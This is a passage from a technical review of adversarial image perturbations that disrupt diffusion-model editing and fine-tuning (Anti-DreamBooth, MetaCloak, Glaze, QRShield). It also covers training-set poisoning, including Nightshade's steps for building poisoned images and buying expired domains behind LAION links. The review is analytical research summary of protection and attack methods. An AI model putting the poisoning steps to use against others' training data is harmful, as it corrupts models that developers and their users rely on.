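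These attacks may also have failed because the optimiser had poor directions to follow and missed perturbations that exist. Each PGD update uses a random timestep and fresh noise, so its gradient is only a rough estimate. Xue and colleagues describe the denoiser's gradient as weak and unstable and take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also be a result of this rough estimation. Averaging the gradient over many noise draws before each update would help to tell these explanations apart.

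### Models without an encoder

Pixel-space diffusion models allow a cleaner comparison because they have no encoder to attack. Xue and Chen ran PGD on three latent models and three pixel-space models, using each model's own weights and noise-prediction loss. They then used the same model to edit the clean and perturbed pictures. The table gives the FID of the edits at each perturbation budget. It also gives the LPIPS distance between the edits and the original pictures, both with no perturbation and at the largest budget.

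| Model | Type | FID, clean | FID, 4/255 | FID, 8/255 | FID, 16/255 | LPIPS, clean | LPIPS, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| DiT | Latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| DeepFloyd stage I | Pixel | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
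| DeepFloyd stage II | Pixel | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

A perturbation budget of 4/255 more than doubled the FID for Stable Diffusion, while a budget of 16/255 had almost no effect on the pixel-space models. DiT, a latent model with a transformer as its denoiser, is also vulnerable, so the weakness is not specific to the convolutional denoisers in early Stable Diffusion.

The six models differ in more than their use of an encoder. DeepFloyd stage II, for example, enlarges pictures and takes a 64 by 64 copy of the picture as a second input. Xue and Chen didn't attack that copy, so the model could still get the picture's broad content from it. The small change in its FID, from 85 to 86, is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Stage I works at only 64 by 64 pixels, which leaves an optimiser far fewer values to change. The fairest comparison is between Guided Diffusion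 and DiT, since both were trained on ImageNet. At the largest budget, their FID rose by 1 and 89 respectively.

The noise that an edit adds helps explain the gap. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where a change of 16/255 becomes about 0.125. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, an edit that starts from step 300 multiplies the image by 0.63 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.78. This shrinks the perturbation to 0.08 per value, about a tenth of the noise. In a latent model, the encoder enlarges the perturbation before the edit adds noise. The noise cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a network can detect a pattern that is weak at each pixel by combining many pixels.

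The conclusion is also limited because all the scores in the table come from attacks on the noise-prediction loss, with the same noisy gradients as before. Xue and Chen also tried PhotoGuard's full-diffusion attack and an attack that pulls the model's prediction towards a target, and both failed on pixel-space models. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry*, a later version of the study, reports that attacks designed for pixel-space models also fail.

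*Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works on pixel-space diffusion models. Its loss disrupts the features inside the denoising network instead of the final noise prediction. The attack also optimises the latent code of an autoencoder that is not part of the model under attack, then decodes it to get the altered image. Shih and colleagues conclude that pixel-space models resist pixel-level attacks but not perceptual-level ones.

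These perturbations differ because they come from searching through a decoder's code. A decoder tends to produce plausible pictures, so the search favours changes along the natural-image manifold over arbitrary pixel patterns. According to the theory, denoising should preserve such changes and remove off-manifold ones. The attack's success is consistent with that prediction, though nobody has measured where the perturbed pictures lie. Its success also means that the table does not show pixel-space models to be robust in general.

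### A study that found the denoiser weakest

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Xue and colleagues. The researchers attacked eight parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in turn. For each part $m$, they looked for the pixel perturbation that changed its output the most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<0.1}\;\left\|f^m(x+\delta,\,p)-f^m(x,\,p)\right\|_2$$

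Here $f^m$ is the output of that part and $p$ is the prompt. The most damaging attack targeted the denoiser's ResNet blocks, which are groups of convolutional layers with shortcuts around them. The table shows some of the results. CLIP measures how well the edit matches the prompt, and SSIM measures how similar the edits of the perturbed and clean pictures are.

| Part attacked | CLIP | SSIM | FID |
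|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean picture) | 34.7 | 1.00 | 168 |
| None (random noise added) | 34.2 | 0.20 | 179 |
| Encoder | 33.8 | 0.23 | 173 |
| Denoiser: ResNet blocks | 29.9 | 0.08 | 206 |
| Denoiser: self-attention | 32.4 | 0.11 | 206 |
| Denoiser: cross-attention | 34.5 | 0.25 | 171 |
| Decoder | 34.1 | 0.22 | 184 |

The phrase "attacking the ResNet blocks" is misleading, because it describes where the researchers measured the loss. They always perturbed the pixels, and the perturbation had to pass through the encoder to reach those blocks, so the attack can exploit the encoder as well as the denoiser. The experiment identifies a good loss for the optimiser, but it doesn't test the denoiser separately, as the latent attack of Xue and colleagues does.

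The ResNet attack also had the advantage of being fitted to the edit that followed, because it targeted the ResNet blocks at each of 15 denoising steps with the prompt included. The encoder attack used no information about the edit. Attacking a later stage cannot explain the whole difference, since attacking the decoder, which comes after the denoiser, did much less. The ResNet features do seem to be an especially useful target.

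The encoder attack barely beat random noise on CLIP and did worse than random noise on SSIM and FID, which is strange given how well PhotoGuard's encoder attack works in other studies. One likely reason is the edit strength of 0.7, which means adding enough noise to reach roughly step 700 of 1,000. According to *VOID*, about a fifth of the perturbation's amplitude remains at that step. The original picture shrinks by the same factor, so the edit depends less on both the picture and the perturbation, and more on the prompt. Xue and colleagues used strengths of 0.2 and 0.3 in their examples, where the encoder's output matters much more.

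The ranking of attacks can change with the amount of noise. *VOID* compared ACE, an attack designed for fine-tuning, with Smooth, an attack optimised for the noisier steps used in editing. For edits starting at step 100, ACE had an FID of 168 and Smooth had 127. For edits starting at step 700, ACE's FID fell to 21, while Smooth's was 124.

The choice of score also matters, because a CLIP score against the prompt can miss the damage that an encoder attack does. Tang and colleagues had found that an edit can lose much of its source picture and still match the prompt. In the 2023 results for InstructPix2Pix, for example, attacking the denoiser lowered the CLIP score more, but attacking the encoder changed the edits more by SSIM (0.13 against 0.15, where lower means more change) and gave a higher FID (181 against 176). InstructPix2Pix also gives its denoiser a copy of the source image's latent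 code without added noise, so an encoder attack can reach the denoiser without being weakened by noise.

In *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, too, the denoiser was the weakest part in only some tests. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, attacking the decoding stage lowered the CLIP score to 27.6, compared with 28.0 for attacking the denoiser. For inpainting with version 1.5, attacking the encoder lowered the score from 34.4 to 33.0, while attacking the denoiser's ResNet module lowered it to 33.4 but changed the pictures more. The paper identifies both the encoder and the ResNet module as more vulnerable than the other parts in that task.

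### Differences that fade before the output

A measurement inside a pixel-space denoiser may explain why a loss on its features can succeed where a loss on its output fails. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* perturbed 200 images using 150 PGD updates on the noise-prediction loss, with a budget of 16/255. It then passed the clean and perturbed versions through the network and recorded the mean squared difference between them after each block, at timesteps from 1 to 100.

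The network was a U-Net with 18 blocks that reduce the picture's resolution, a middle block, and 18 more that restore the resolution. The clean and perturbed versions differed little in the first half and the middle block. The difference grew large partway through the second half, then shrank before the output. The researchers suggest that the shortcuts between the two halves cause this pattern. Shortcuts from the earliest blocks feed the last blocks features that the perturbation has barely changed.

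A good denoiser should produce some convergence at the output, because the correct prediction is the same for the clean and perturbed pictures if both receive the same random noise. The peak needs more caution, because some blocks may produce larger values than others, and a raw squared difference does not correct for that. A comparison with random perturbations of the same size would also show whether the pattern is specific to attacks.

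Even so, the measurement could explain why the results conflict. The noise-prediction loss depends only on the output, where the effect of the perturbation has mostly faded. The losses used in the 2023 study and by Shih and colleagues depend on features inside the network, where the effect can be much larger. So the denoiser probably has a weakness that Xue and colleagues' tests were poorly suited to find. In ordinary attacks such as AdvDM and PhotoGuard, the encoder still looks like the main cause of the damage.

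### Why leaving the manifold is not enough

These results count against the simplest off-manifold account, in which leaving the natural-image manifold is enough to make a diffusion model fail. Almost any small perturbation moves a picture off the manifold, including the ones Xue and Chen made for pixel-space models. At 16/255, those pictures should be about as far from the manifold as the ones that ruined Stable Diffusion's edits, yet the pixel-space models edited them almost normally. Pixel-space models can even clean pictures that other people have perturbed to attack Stable Diffusion.

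Ordinary pixel perturbations seem to do harm only when some component turns a small change in pixels into a large change in the latent code. The manifold may still help explain why the encoder does this, since training it to reconstruct natural images does little to limit its response to off-manifold changes. If so, an encoder trained to map nearby images to nearby codes should make latent diffusion much harder to attack, even though the perturbed images would be just as far from the manifold.

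## Fine-tuning on perturbed images

Fine-tuning a model on perturbed images stores the damage in its weights, so it appears in every new picture of the subject. Image owners can cause this damage fairly reliably if they perturb every training image, but one clean image among four can undo much of it. The main explanation is that the model learns the perturbation as part of the subject and associates it with the subject's name. This explanation has decent evidence and does not depend on how far the images lie from the natural-image manifold.

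### A target that moves

An owner who perturbs an image to prevent edits is attacking a network whose weights stay fixed. DreamBooth, however, trains the weights for about 1,000 steps to predict noise better on the perturbed images. Training may therefore simply remove the extra error that the perturbation causes in the original model. The owner needs the fine-tuned model to fail, and the perturbation affects that model only through its training.

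Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\eta}\; L_{\text{noise}}(x;\,\theta^*) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{DB}}(x+\delta;\,\theta).$$

In the inner problem, the trainer fine-tunes on the perturbed images $x+\delta$ and gets weights $\theta^*$. In the outer problem, the owner chooses $\delta$ so that a model with weights $\theta^*$ predicts noise badly on the clean images $x$. $L_{\text{DB}}$ is DreamBooth's loss, which adds the error on the subject's images to a weighted error on generic images of the same class.

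An exact gradient would have to pass back through all the training steps, and Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) note in *MetaCloak* that this would not fit in most machines' memory. Both papers therefore use a surrogate, the owner's own copy of the model, and raise its error on the perturbed images. The clean image $x$ does not contain $\delta$, so the outer loss depends on $\delta$ only through the trained weights, and the practical methods ignore that dependence. In effect, they apply AdvDM's attack, which raises the noise-prediction error, to a model that keeps changing.

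The theory predicts that a good fixed denoiser will remove a displacement off the latent manifold, but that one fine-tuned on displaced codes will learn to treat them as ordinary data and pull samples towards them. Such a displacement can therefore do lasting damage to a fine-tuned model.

### Training a surrogate alongside the perturbation

Le and colleagues tested two methods. The simpler one fully trains a surrogate on clean pictures of a person and then runs 100 PGD updates against it. The other, called ASPL, starts with the pretrained model as its surrogate and repeats three steps:

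1. Copy the surrogate and fine-tune the copy on a few clean pictures of the person.
2. Run PGD against the copy to raise its noise-prediction error on the pictures that need protection.
3. Fine-tune the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed pictures.

The third step keeps the surrogate close to the model a real trainer would have, because that trainer sees only perturbed images. ASPL takes about five minutes on a data-centre GPU, and the simpler method takes two.

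Anti-DreamBooth tested a perturbation method called ASPL on four photographs of each of 100 people, 50 from each of two face datasets. It used DreamBooth to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each person's photographs, then generated 30 pictures per prompt. On VGGFace2, a face detector found no face in 7 per cent of pictures when the training photographs were clean and in 63 per cent after ASPL. When it did find a face, the average similarity to the real person fell from 0.63 to 0.33. The effect was smaller on CelebA-HQ, where the share of pictures with no detected face rose from 10 to 31 per cent. Forty people also judged sets of six pictures from the VGGFace2 models, and the average number they considered good quality fell from 4.72 to 0.42 per set.

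Le and colleagues say that ASPL works better than the simpler method because it imitates the real training more closely. The results only partly support this. The simpler method reached 56 per cent on VGGFace2, a little below ASPL, but 34 per cent on CelebA-HQ, a little above it.

The perturbation also has to be fairly large. On VGGFace2, the failure rate was 8 per cent with a budget of 0.01 on normalised pixel values, 44 per cent at 0.03, 63 per cent at the default of 0.05, and 80 per cent at 0.15. At the default budget, the LPIPS distance from the original photographs was 0.21.

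### Many surrogates and random transformations

MetaCloak tries to fix two weaknesses of ASPL: a perturbation can overfit to one surrogate's training run, and simple blurring can disable it. It keeps five surrogates at different stages of training. If a full run took 1,000 steps, the first would start after 200 steps on clean pictures, the second after 400, and so on.

In each of 4,000 rounds, MetaCloak picks a surrogate at random, copies it, and trains the copy for one step on the perturbed pictures to estimate how training will change the model. It then randomly blurs, flips or crops the pictures, measures the copy's noise-prediction error on them, and changes the pixels of the untransformed pictures to raise that error. The surrogate also trains for one step per round. Perturbing one person's pictures takes about three GPU hours.

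Liu, Fan and colleagues compared methods at a perturbation budget of 11/255. The table gives the face detector's average confidence on pictures generated by the fine-tuned models, so lower values are better for the owner. For the "transformed" columns, the trainer blurred, flipped, cropped and resized the owner's pictures before training.

| Perturbation | VGGFace2 | VGGFace2, transformed | CelebA-HQ | CelebA-HQ, transformed |
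|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AdvDM | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Fully trained surrogate | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ASPL | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| MetaCloak | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Only MetaCloak still worked well after the transformations. Most of that advantage comes from including random transformations in the optimisation. On VGGFace2, adding the pool of surrogates to ASPL lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.79, adding the transformations instead lowered it to 0.52, and adding both lowered it to 0.43. When the trainer did not transform the pictures, MetaCloak was not clearly better than ASPL on VGGFace2. Its detection score was slightly lower, but ASPL's faces looked less like the real person.

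AdvDM and PhotoGuard, which use a fixed model, left the faces easy to detect. This supports the view that fine-tuning needs its own kind of attack, but the conclusion depends on the measure. Images generated after training on AdvDM-perturbed photos still had a face but looked much worse than those from clean training. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) compared eight methods on 50 people and 50 groups of artworks. On faces, FID was 200 for clean training, 381 for MetaCloak, 379 for Mist, 363 for PhotoGuard and 356 for ASPL. Two fixed-model methods, Mist and PhotoGuard, beat ASPL on FID, although ASPL did better on most other quality scores.

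In that comparison, SimAC, a refinement of ASPL, did best at 4/255, while MetaCloak led on most quality measures at 16/255. Results varied a lot between people. Ye and colleagues attribute this mainly to DreamBooth's sensitivity to its training pictures, since models trained on more consistent clean photographs produced cleaner output.

### Glaze and the style of an artwork

Artists usually care more about whether a model can copy their style than about which objects it draws. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Glaze* that earlier perturbations waste much of their budget on shifting features for objects and layout. They therefore choose a target that differs from the artwork mainly in style.

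Glaze first picks a target style that is moderately far from the artist's own in the model's feature space. It then uses an image-editing model to make a copy $x_T$ of the artwork $x$ in that style, for example as a Van Gogh painting with the same subject and composition. Finally, it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\left\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x_T)\right\|^2+\alpha\,\max\left(\text{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x)-p,\;0\right),$$

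where $\Phi$ is the network that extracts the image's features and $\alpha$ is a weight. The first term moves the artwork's features towards those of the restyled copy. The second is zero while the LPIPS distance from the original stays below the budget $p$, usually 0.05, and grows once it exceeds that. The optimisation takes 500 steps, or 1.2 minutes on a GPU and 7.3 on an ordinary processor. There is no surrogate training, so Glaze is close to PhotoGuard's encoder attack with a different target and a perceptual budget.

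Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on 4 working artists and 195 historical ones. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 80 per cent of each artist's pictures, generated new ones from the captions of the rest, and used CLIP to rank 40 genres by how likely each was for each new picture. A picture counted as a "genre shift" if the artist's genre was not among the top three. For working artists, the rate was 2.4 per cent without Glaze and 96.4 per cent with it. For historical artists, it rose from 1.3 to 96.0 per cent, although Stable Diffusion had already been trained on some of their work. Doubling the perturbation budget raised the overall rate only from 96.0 to 98.2 per cent. Most artists who rated the results also judged the protection successful.

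Choosing three genres at random would miss the right one 92.5 per cent of the time, so CLIP could hardly detect the artist's genre in the protected case. But a genre is much broader than a personal style, and the metric cannot distinguish a good picture in the wrong style from a broken picture.

Other groups found weaker effects. In portrait experiments by Liu, Fan and colleagues, Glaze left faces detectable and recognisable. This was not a fair test, because Glaze was not designed to hide faces and their version used an unrelated target image instead of a restyled copy. The later paper that introduced QRShield, described below, made a more relevant comparison on artworks. After full fine-tuning, pictures from models trained on Glaze-perturbed art and on clean art had an average CLIP similarity of 0.90. This does not directly contradict the genre results, because two pictures can share their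 content and still differ in style.

### The wrong meaning for a rare word

*Rethinking and Defending Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains the damage as shortcut learning, in which a network learns an easy but misleading pattern instead of the intended one. DreamBooth trains on pairs such as a portrait and the prompt "a photo of sks person". In the pretrained model, the word "person" already has a learned meaning, but the rare identifier "sks" has almost none. If the portrait carries a strong pattern that does not fit the word "person", training can reduce the loss most easily by associating "sks" with that pattern.

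One experiment tested whether perturbed pictures stop matching their prompts. It used CLIP to turn clean portraits, perturbed portraits and phrases about people into vectors, and plotted them in two dimensions. The perturbed portraits were farther from the phrases about people than the clean ones were. CLIP was also more likely to label the perturbed portraits "noise" when choosing between "person" and "noise".

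Their more direct evidence comes from the fine-tuned model. When they prompted it with the identifier alone, it produced the noise pattern, and when they added "person", it produced noisy portraits. The model had therefore learned the pattern as at least part of the identifier's meaning.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also report that random noise of the same strength does not impair fine-tuning. Random noise moves a picture about as far from the natural-image manifold as an adversarial perturbation does, so, as with edits, distance from the manifold cannot explain the damage. On their account, random noise is harmless because it barely changes how the model represents the picture's meaning.

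The link to CLIP is less certain. Stable Diffusion's denoiser receives a portrait's latent code, not its CLIP vector, and a portrait whose CLIP vector resembles that of noise may not have a latent code that resembles noise. A simpler explanation is that the encoder turns an optimised perturbation into a large change in the latent code, which the denoiser then learns to reproduce. This would also explain why the generated portraits look worse than the training pictures, which Liu, Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the model has learned an abstract idea of noise. Decoding the training pictures' latent codes without fine-tuning would show how much of the distortion is already in the codes.

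The two explanations are compatible. The encoder may determine what strange pattern the denoiser receives, while shortcut learning determines which word the model associates with it.

### A separate name for the noise

If the model ties the noise to the identifier because no other word in the prompt describes it, adding a phrase for the noise should help. Liu, Chen and colleagues add "with XX noisy pattern" to the prompts for the perturbed portraits and "without XX noisy pattern" to the prompts for the generic pictures of people. They then generate pictures by prompting for the person "without XX noisy pattern".

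They also steer generation away from a second prompt, "noisy, abstract, pattern, low quality". At each step, the sampler uses

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,c_{\text{person}})-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,c_{\text{noisy}}),$$

with $w=7.5$, so it exaggerates the difference between what the model predicts for the wanted and unwanted prompts.

In one test, the new prompts alone raised the identity score from −0.27 to 0.16 and the quality score from −0.43 to 0.04. Restoring the pictures before training, without the new prompts, raised identity only to −0.22 and quality to 0.03. Using both raised identity to 0.26 and quality to 0.51. The following results for seven protections use the full combination, so they do not measure the effect of the prompts alone.

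| Protection | Identity, no remedy | Identity, full remedy | Quality, no remedy | Quality, full remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained surrogate | −0.43 | 0.23 | −0.54 | 0.65 |
| ASPL | −0.67 | 0.09 | −0.52 | 0.62 |
| ASPL with several base models | −0.62 | 0.09 | −0.50 | 0.63 |
| MetaCloak | −0.35 | 0.38 | −0.53 | 0.58 |
| AdvDM | −0.27 | 0.29 | −0.36 | 0.67 |
| PhotoGuard | −0.18 | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0.63 |
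| Glaze | −0.28 | 0.31 | −0.28 | 0.66 |

The remedy improved both scores for every protection. But ordinary training on clean pictures scored only −0.13 for identity and 0.15 for quality, lower than every model trained with the remedy. Removing a perturbation cannot make a picture better than clean, so some of the gain must come from the restoration or the guidance. The right comparison is with models trained on clean pictures that went through the same procedure. The experiment also covered only four people.

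The wording of the phrase used for the noise matters a lot. On one person's pictures, protected with MetaCloak, 15 phrases gave average scores from −0.04 to −0.61. The best was "t@j noisy pattern" and the worst was "bhi noisy perturbation". This is more variation than one would expect if the model only needed a spare word to hold the pattern. Still, the pattern the model learned for the new phrase closely resembled the one ordinary training had attached to the identifier, which is good evidence that the noise became attached to the phrase instead.

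### Later designs

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to make these perturbations stronger, less visible or less demanding to compute. *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the middle block of the denoiser, whose features researchers call h-space. Earlier work had found that moving these features in certain directions changes a picture's content, such as a person's facial appearance.

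HAAD freezes all of the surrogate except the middle block. In each round, it updates that block's weights to reduce the noise-prediction error and updates the pixels to increase it. HAAD resembles ASPL but adapts less of the surrogate. Its loss is still the error at the denoiser's output, whereas the attack by Shih and colleagues on pixel-space models disrupts internal features directly.

A variant, HAAD-KV, trains only the matrices that feed the prompt into the middle block. These are about 0.05 per cent of the parameters that HAAD updates, and personalisation changes them substantially. HAAD-KV had the best score in 10 of 12 comparisons on faces and artworks, and Xu and colleagues found it more damaging than HAAD. A surrogate apparently needs to imitate only the important changes that the trainer makes.

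Devulapally, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Unlearning*, try to keep the altered image within the distribution of natural images. They encode the image and run the diffusion process backwards to turn its code into noise. A small network changes that noise, then four denoising steps and the decoder turn it back into an image. They train the network to raise the noise-prediction error of a personalised model while keeping the pixel changes small. Training takes 8 to 12 hours, after which each new image takes less than 0.2 seconds.

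The number of denoising steps has to balance picture quality against protection. In a toy experiment with points on a spiral, eight steps removed most of the change, as the theory of denoising predicts. Four steps kept the points near the spiral but let them end up in different places along it. With images, a single step harmed picture quality, and more than about 220 steps removed the protection.

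All methods in the comparison had a budget of 10/255, but the typical change per pixel value was about 2/255 for this method and 6/255 for MetaCloak, as calculated from the reported signal-to-noise ratios. Even after purification, textual inversion on the altered CelebA-HQ portraits produced pictures without a detectable face 82 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for MetaCloak.

If the altered portraits are close to the natural-image manifold, an image can disrupt fine-tuning without leaving it. Devulapally and colleagues checked closeness to the manifold directly only for the spiral, where the correct shape is known. For portraits, the evidence is that the changes are small and the pictures look natural, but both can also be true of an image slightly off the manifold.

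In *QRShield*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2026) do nearly the opposite and push the latent code towards an artificial pattern. They found that removing fine detail from a code changes the denoiser's prediction more than removing coarse detail does, even when the fine detail contains less energy. They also found that repeating patterns do more damage, and that moving one of the code's four channels towards a pattern usually moves the others towards it too.

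QRShield therefore builds a pattern of +1s and −1s with as much fine detail as possible, repeats it in a two-by-two grid, and uses the result for all four channels and all of an artist's pictures. PGD then changes each picture to bring its code closer to the pattern. Like Glaze, QRShield does not run the denoiser at this stage. It takes 11 seconds and 3 GB of memory per picture on one consumer GPU, compared with 58 seconds and 16 GB for Mist.

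The table compares pictures from models trained on clean work by 12 artists with pictures from models trained on perturbed work by the same artists. LoRA, in the second column, trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole denoiser. A higher FID means the pictures differ more from the clean model's.

| Perturbation | FID, full denoiser | FID, DreamBooth with LoRA | FID, textual inversion |
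|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 142 | 223 | 247 |
| Glaze | 149 | 175 | 179 |
| SimAC | 143 | 237 | 269 |
| Mist | 186 | 328 | 249 |
| QRShield | 307 | 383 | 306 |

Each artist's FID is calculated from only 60 pictures per model, so small differences mean little, but QRShield's lead with full training is large. Much of that lead comes from repetition. FID fell from 307 to 179 without the two-by-two grid, and was 189 with an eight-by-eight grid.

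No photograph or painting is likely to have a latent code like this pattern, so QRShield probably pushes codes off the latent manifold, and the fine-tuned denoiser learns the displacement instead of removing it. QRShield's success also weakens the case for elaborate surrogates, because a consistent, easily learned pattern in every training picture can apparently disrupt fine-tuning without any simulation of the training, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

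### When the owner's assumptions fail

Most of these experiments perturb every training picture, but a trainer may also find older pictures that the owner published without protection. Le et al. and Liu, Fan et al. both tested sets of four pictures that mixed perturbed and unperturbed ones.

| Perturbed pictures out of four | ASPL: no face found | ASPL: identity score | MetaCloak: face-detection confidence |
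|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 63% | 0.33 | 0.07 |

ASPL weakened gradually, but MetaCloak lost most of its effect with a single clean picture. When the trainer also transformed the pictures, MetaCloak declined less abruptly, and confidence rose from 0.49 for a fully perturbed set to 0.66 with one clean picture. The shortcut explanation suggests that one clean portrait with the same identifier can matter so much because the model can no longer fit all its training pictures by making the identifier mean noise. Shan and colleagues report a more gradual loss for Glaze, which artists still rated as largely effective when only a quarter of the pictures were protected.

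The owner may also guess the base model wrong, but this made little difference in tests among early versions of Stable Diffusion. ASPL perturbations made on version 1.4 caused 62 per cent of pictures from version 2.1 to have no detectable face, compared with 63 per cent for those made on 2.1 itself. QRShield reached an FID of 307 on version 2.1 whether the owner had used the encoder from 1.5 or 2.1. QRShield attacks only the encoder, so the match suggests that the two versions have nearly identical encoders, which would make this an easy test of transfer. In a harder test, Glaze achieved a genre shift above 94 per cent when the artist's feature extractor differed from the trainer's in both architecture and training data. Mo and colleagues leave models without a U-Net denoiser to future work, and perturbations made for editing were weaker on one such model, Stable Diffusion 3.

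Changing the training prompt has a less clear effect. When the trainer replaced "sks" with "t@t", the share of ASPL pictures without a face fell from 63 to 34 per cent, but the faces that appeared still looked unlike the person. When the trainer used "a dslr portrait of sks person" and later asked for "a photo", nearly every picture had a face of normal quality, but the identity score was only 0.15. It is unclear how much of this poor likeness came from the perturbation, because changing the prompt after training might have reduced the likeness even with clean pictures.

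Finally, the trainer may use a different fine-tuning method. ASPL simulates full DreamBooth training, but it also worked against textual inversion and LoRA. The identity score fell from 0.50 to 0.12 with textual inversion and from 0.52 to 0.23 with LoRA. QRShield had its highest FID with LoRA. However, Liu, Fan and colleagues found LoRA more resistant to MetaCloak on a commercial training service. They suggest that training fewer weights makes the model less able to overfit to the perturbation.

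## Poisoned training sets and the filtering of training data

An owner who can perturb a whole fine-tuning set controls only a tiny share of a large training set, which may hold hundreds of millions of images. Yet 50 to 100 perturbed images can change what a model draws for an ordinary word such as "dog", at least in experiments of moderate size, because most words are paired with surprisingly few images. The perturbed images seem to do this damage by teaching the model to connect a word with the wrong features. The perturbation hides the mismatch from people, but mislabelled photographs do the same damage without leaving the natural-image manifold.

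### Few images for each word

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it partly on LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million captioned images from the web. The developers of Nightshade, which shifts an image's features towards another concept, counted how often each noun occurs in those captions. Over 92 per cent of the nouns each appear with fewer than 240,000 images, or less than 0.04 per cent of the collection.

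A model learns what "dragon" looks like mainly from images whose captions mention dragons. The rest of the training set teaches it to draw in general but has little influence on that word. Someone who wants to change the meaning of "dragon" therefore has to outweigh only the dragon pictures, not all 600 million images. Counting the captions that contain a word somewhat understates how many images teach the model its meaning, since a picture captioned "puppy" also teaches it about dogs.

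Getting images into such a set can be cheap. LAION collections are lists of links, and some of the linked domains are for sale. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) identified captions in LAION-400M whose images were on domains that someone could buy for $1,000 in total. The researchers replaced 1,000 of the images in their own copy, or 0.00025 per cent of the set, and trained a CLIP model on it. The model then gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label in 60 per cent of cases. This is easier than changing the meaning of a word, because the attack only has to work on one picture, and CLIP doesn't generate images. But it shows that poisoning a tiny share of a large set can be enough when the target is narrow.

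### How Nightshade builds a poison

Suppose the goal is a model that draws cats when someone asks for dogs. Nightshade starts with a pool of real dog pictures and their captions, and works in three steps:

1. Choose typical captions. Nightshade turns each caption into a vector, compares it with the vector for "dog", and samples from the closest ones. This leaves out captions that mention a dog only in passing.
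2. Generate anchor images. An image model draws cats from a plain prompt such as "a photo of a cat".
3. Perturb the real dog pictures until their features match those of the anchors.

If $x$ is a dog picture, $x_A$ its anchor and $\Phi$ the network that extracts features, the third step solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\left\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x_A)\right\|^2 \qquad \text{where} \qquad \text{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x)\le p.$$

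This is nearly the same optimisation as in Glaze, but the target is a picture of a different subject instead of a restyled copy. The finished poison looks to a person like an accurately captioned picture of a dog, but it trains the model to associate the dog caption with features similar to a cat's.

The first two steps are meant to increase the effect of each poisoned image. Every training image pushes the model's weights in some direction. If 50 images push the same way, their combined effect is 50 times that of one image, but if they push in unrelated directions, it is only about 7 times ($\sqrt{50}$). Anchors from a single plain prompt vary less than photographs of cats, which differ in pose, background and lighting. Using captions that are clearly about dogs concentrates the effect on the same word.

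The perturbation hides the mismatch between image and caption, and it probably doesn't make the poisoning more effective. A generated image of a cat captioned "a photo of a dog" should teach the model the same false association at least as well, but anyone who looked at the pair would see the mistake.

### How many poisons a model needs

The Nightshade paper tests its attack on a latent diffusion model trained from scratch on 1 million image-caption pairs, and on pretrained models, including Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, that were trained further on 100,000 new pairs. An attack counts as successful when CLIP recognises the generated images as the wrong concept.

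The baseline in the Nightshade paper was plain mislabelling, with pictures of cats captioned as dogs. It worked but needed 500 to 1,000 images, whereas 50 Nightshade images gave a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent. The baseline matters for the off-manifold explanation because it used ordinary photographs, which shows that a model can learn the wrong meaning for a word from images on the natural-image manifold if their captions are wrong.

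The developers also express the requirement as about 2 per cent of a concept's clean training data. This agrees with the figure of 50 poisons for a fairly common word. If "dog" has 2,500 images in the million-pair set, 2 per cent is 50. Many words have fewer images. A concept that appears with 0.04 per cent of images has 400 in the full set and 40 in a new batch of 100,000, so 50 poisons would outnumber the clean images in that batch.

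This makes it hard to apply the figure of 50 to the largest models. If the proportion holds in a set of 600 million, a concept with 240,000 images would need 4,800 poisons, and "dog" would need many more. That is still a tiny share of the set, and a community of artists could produce that many, but one artist probably could not. Continued training may also make the attack look stronger than it is, because no later clean images correct what the model learned from the poisons. But companies update finished models with new data, so continued training is a realistic test.

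### Spread to other words and general breakdown

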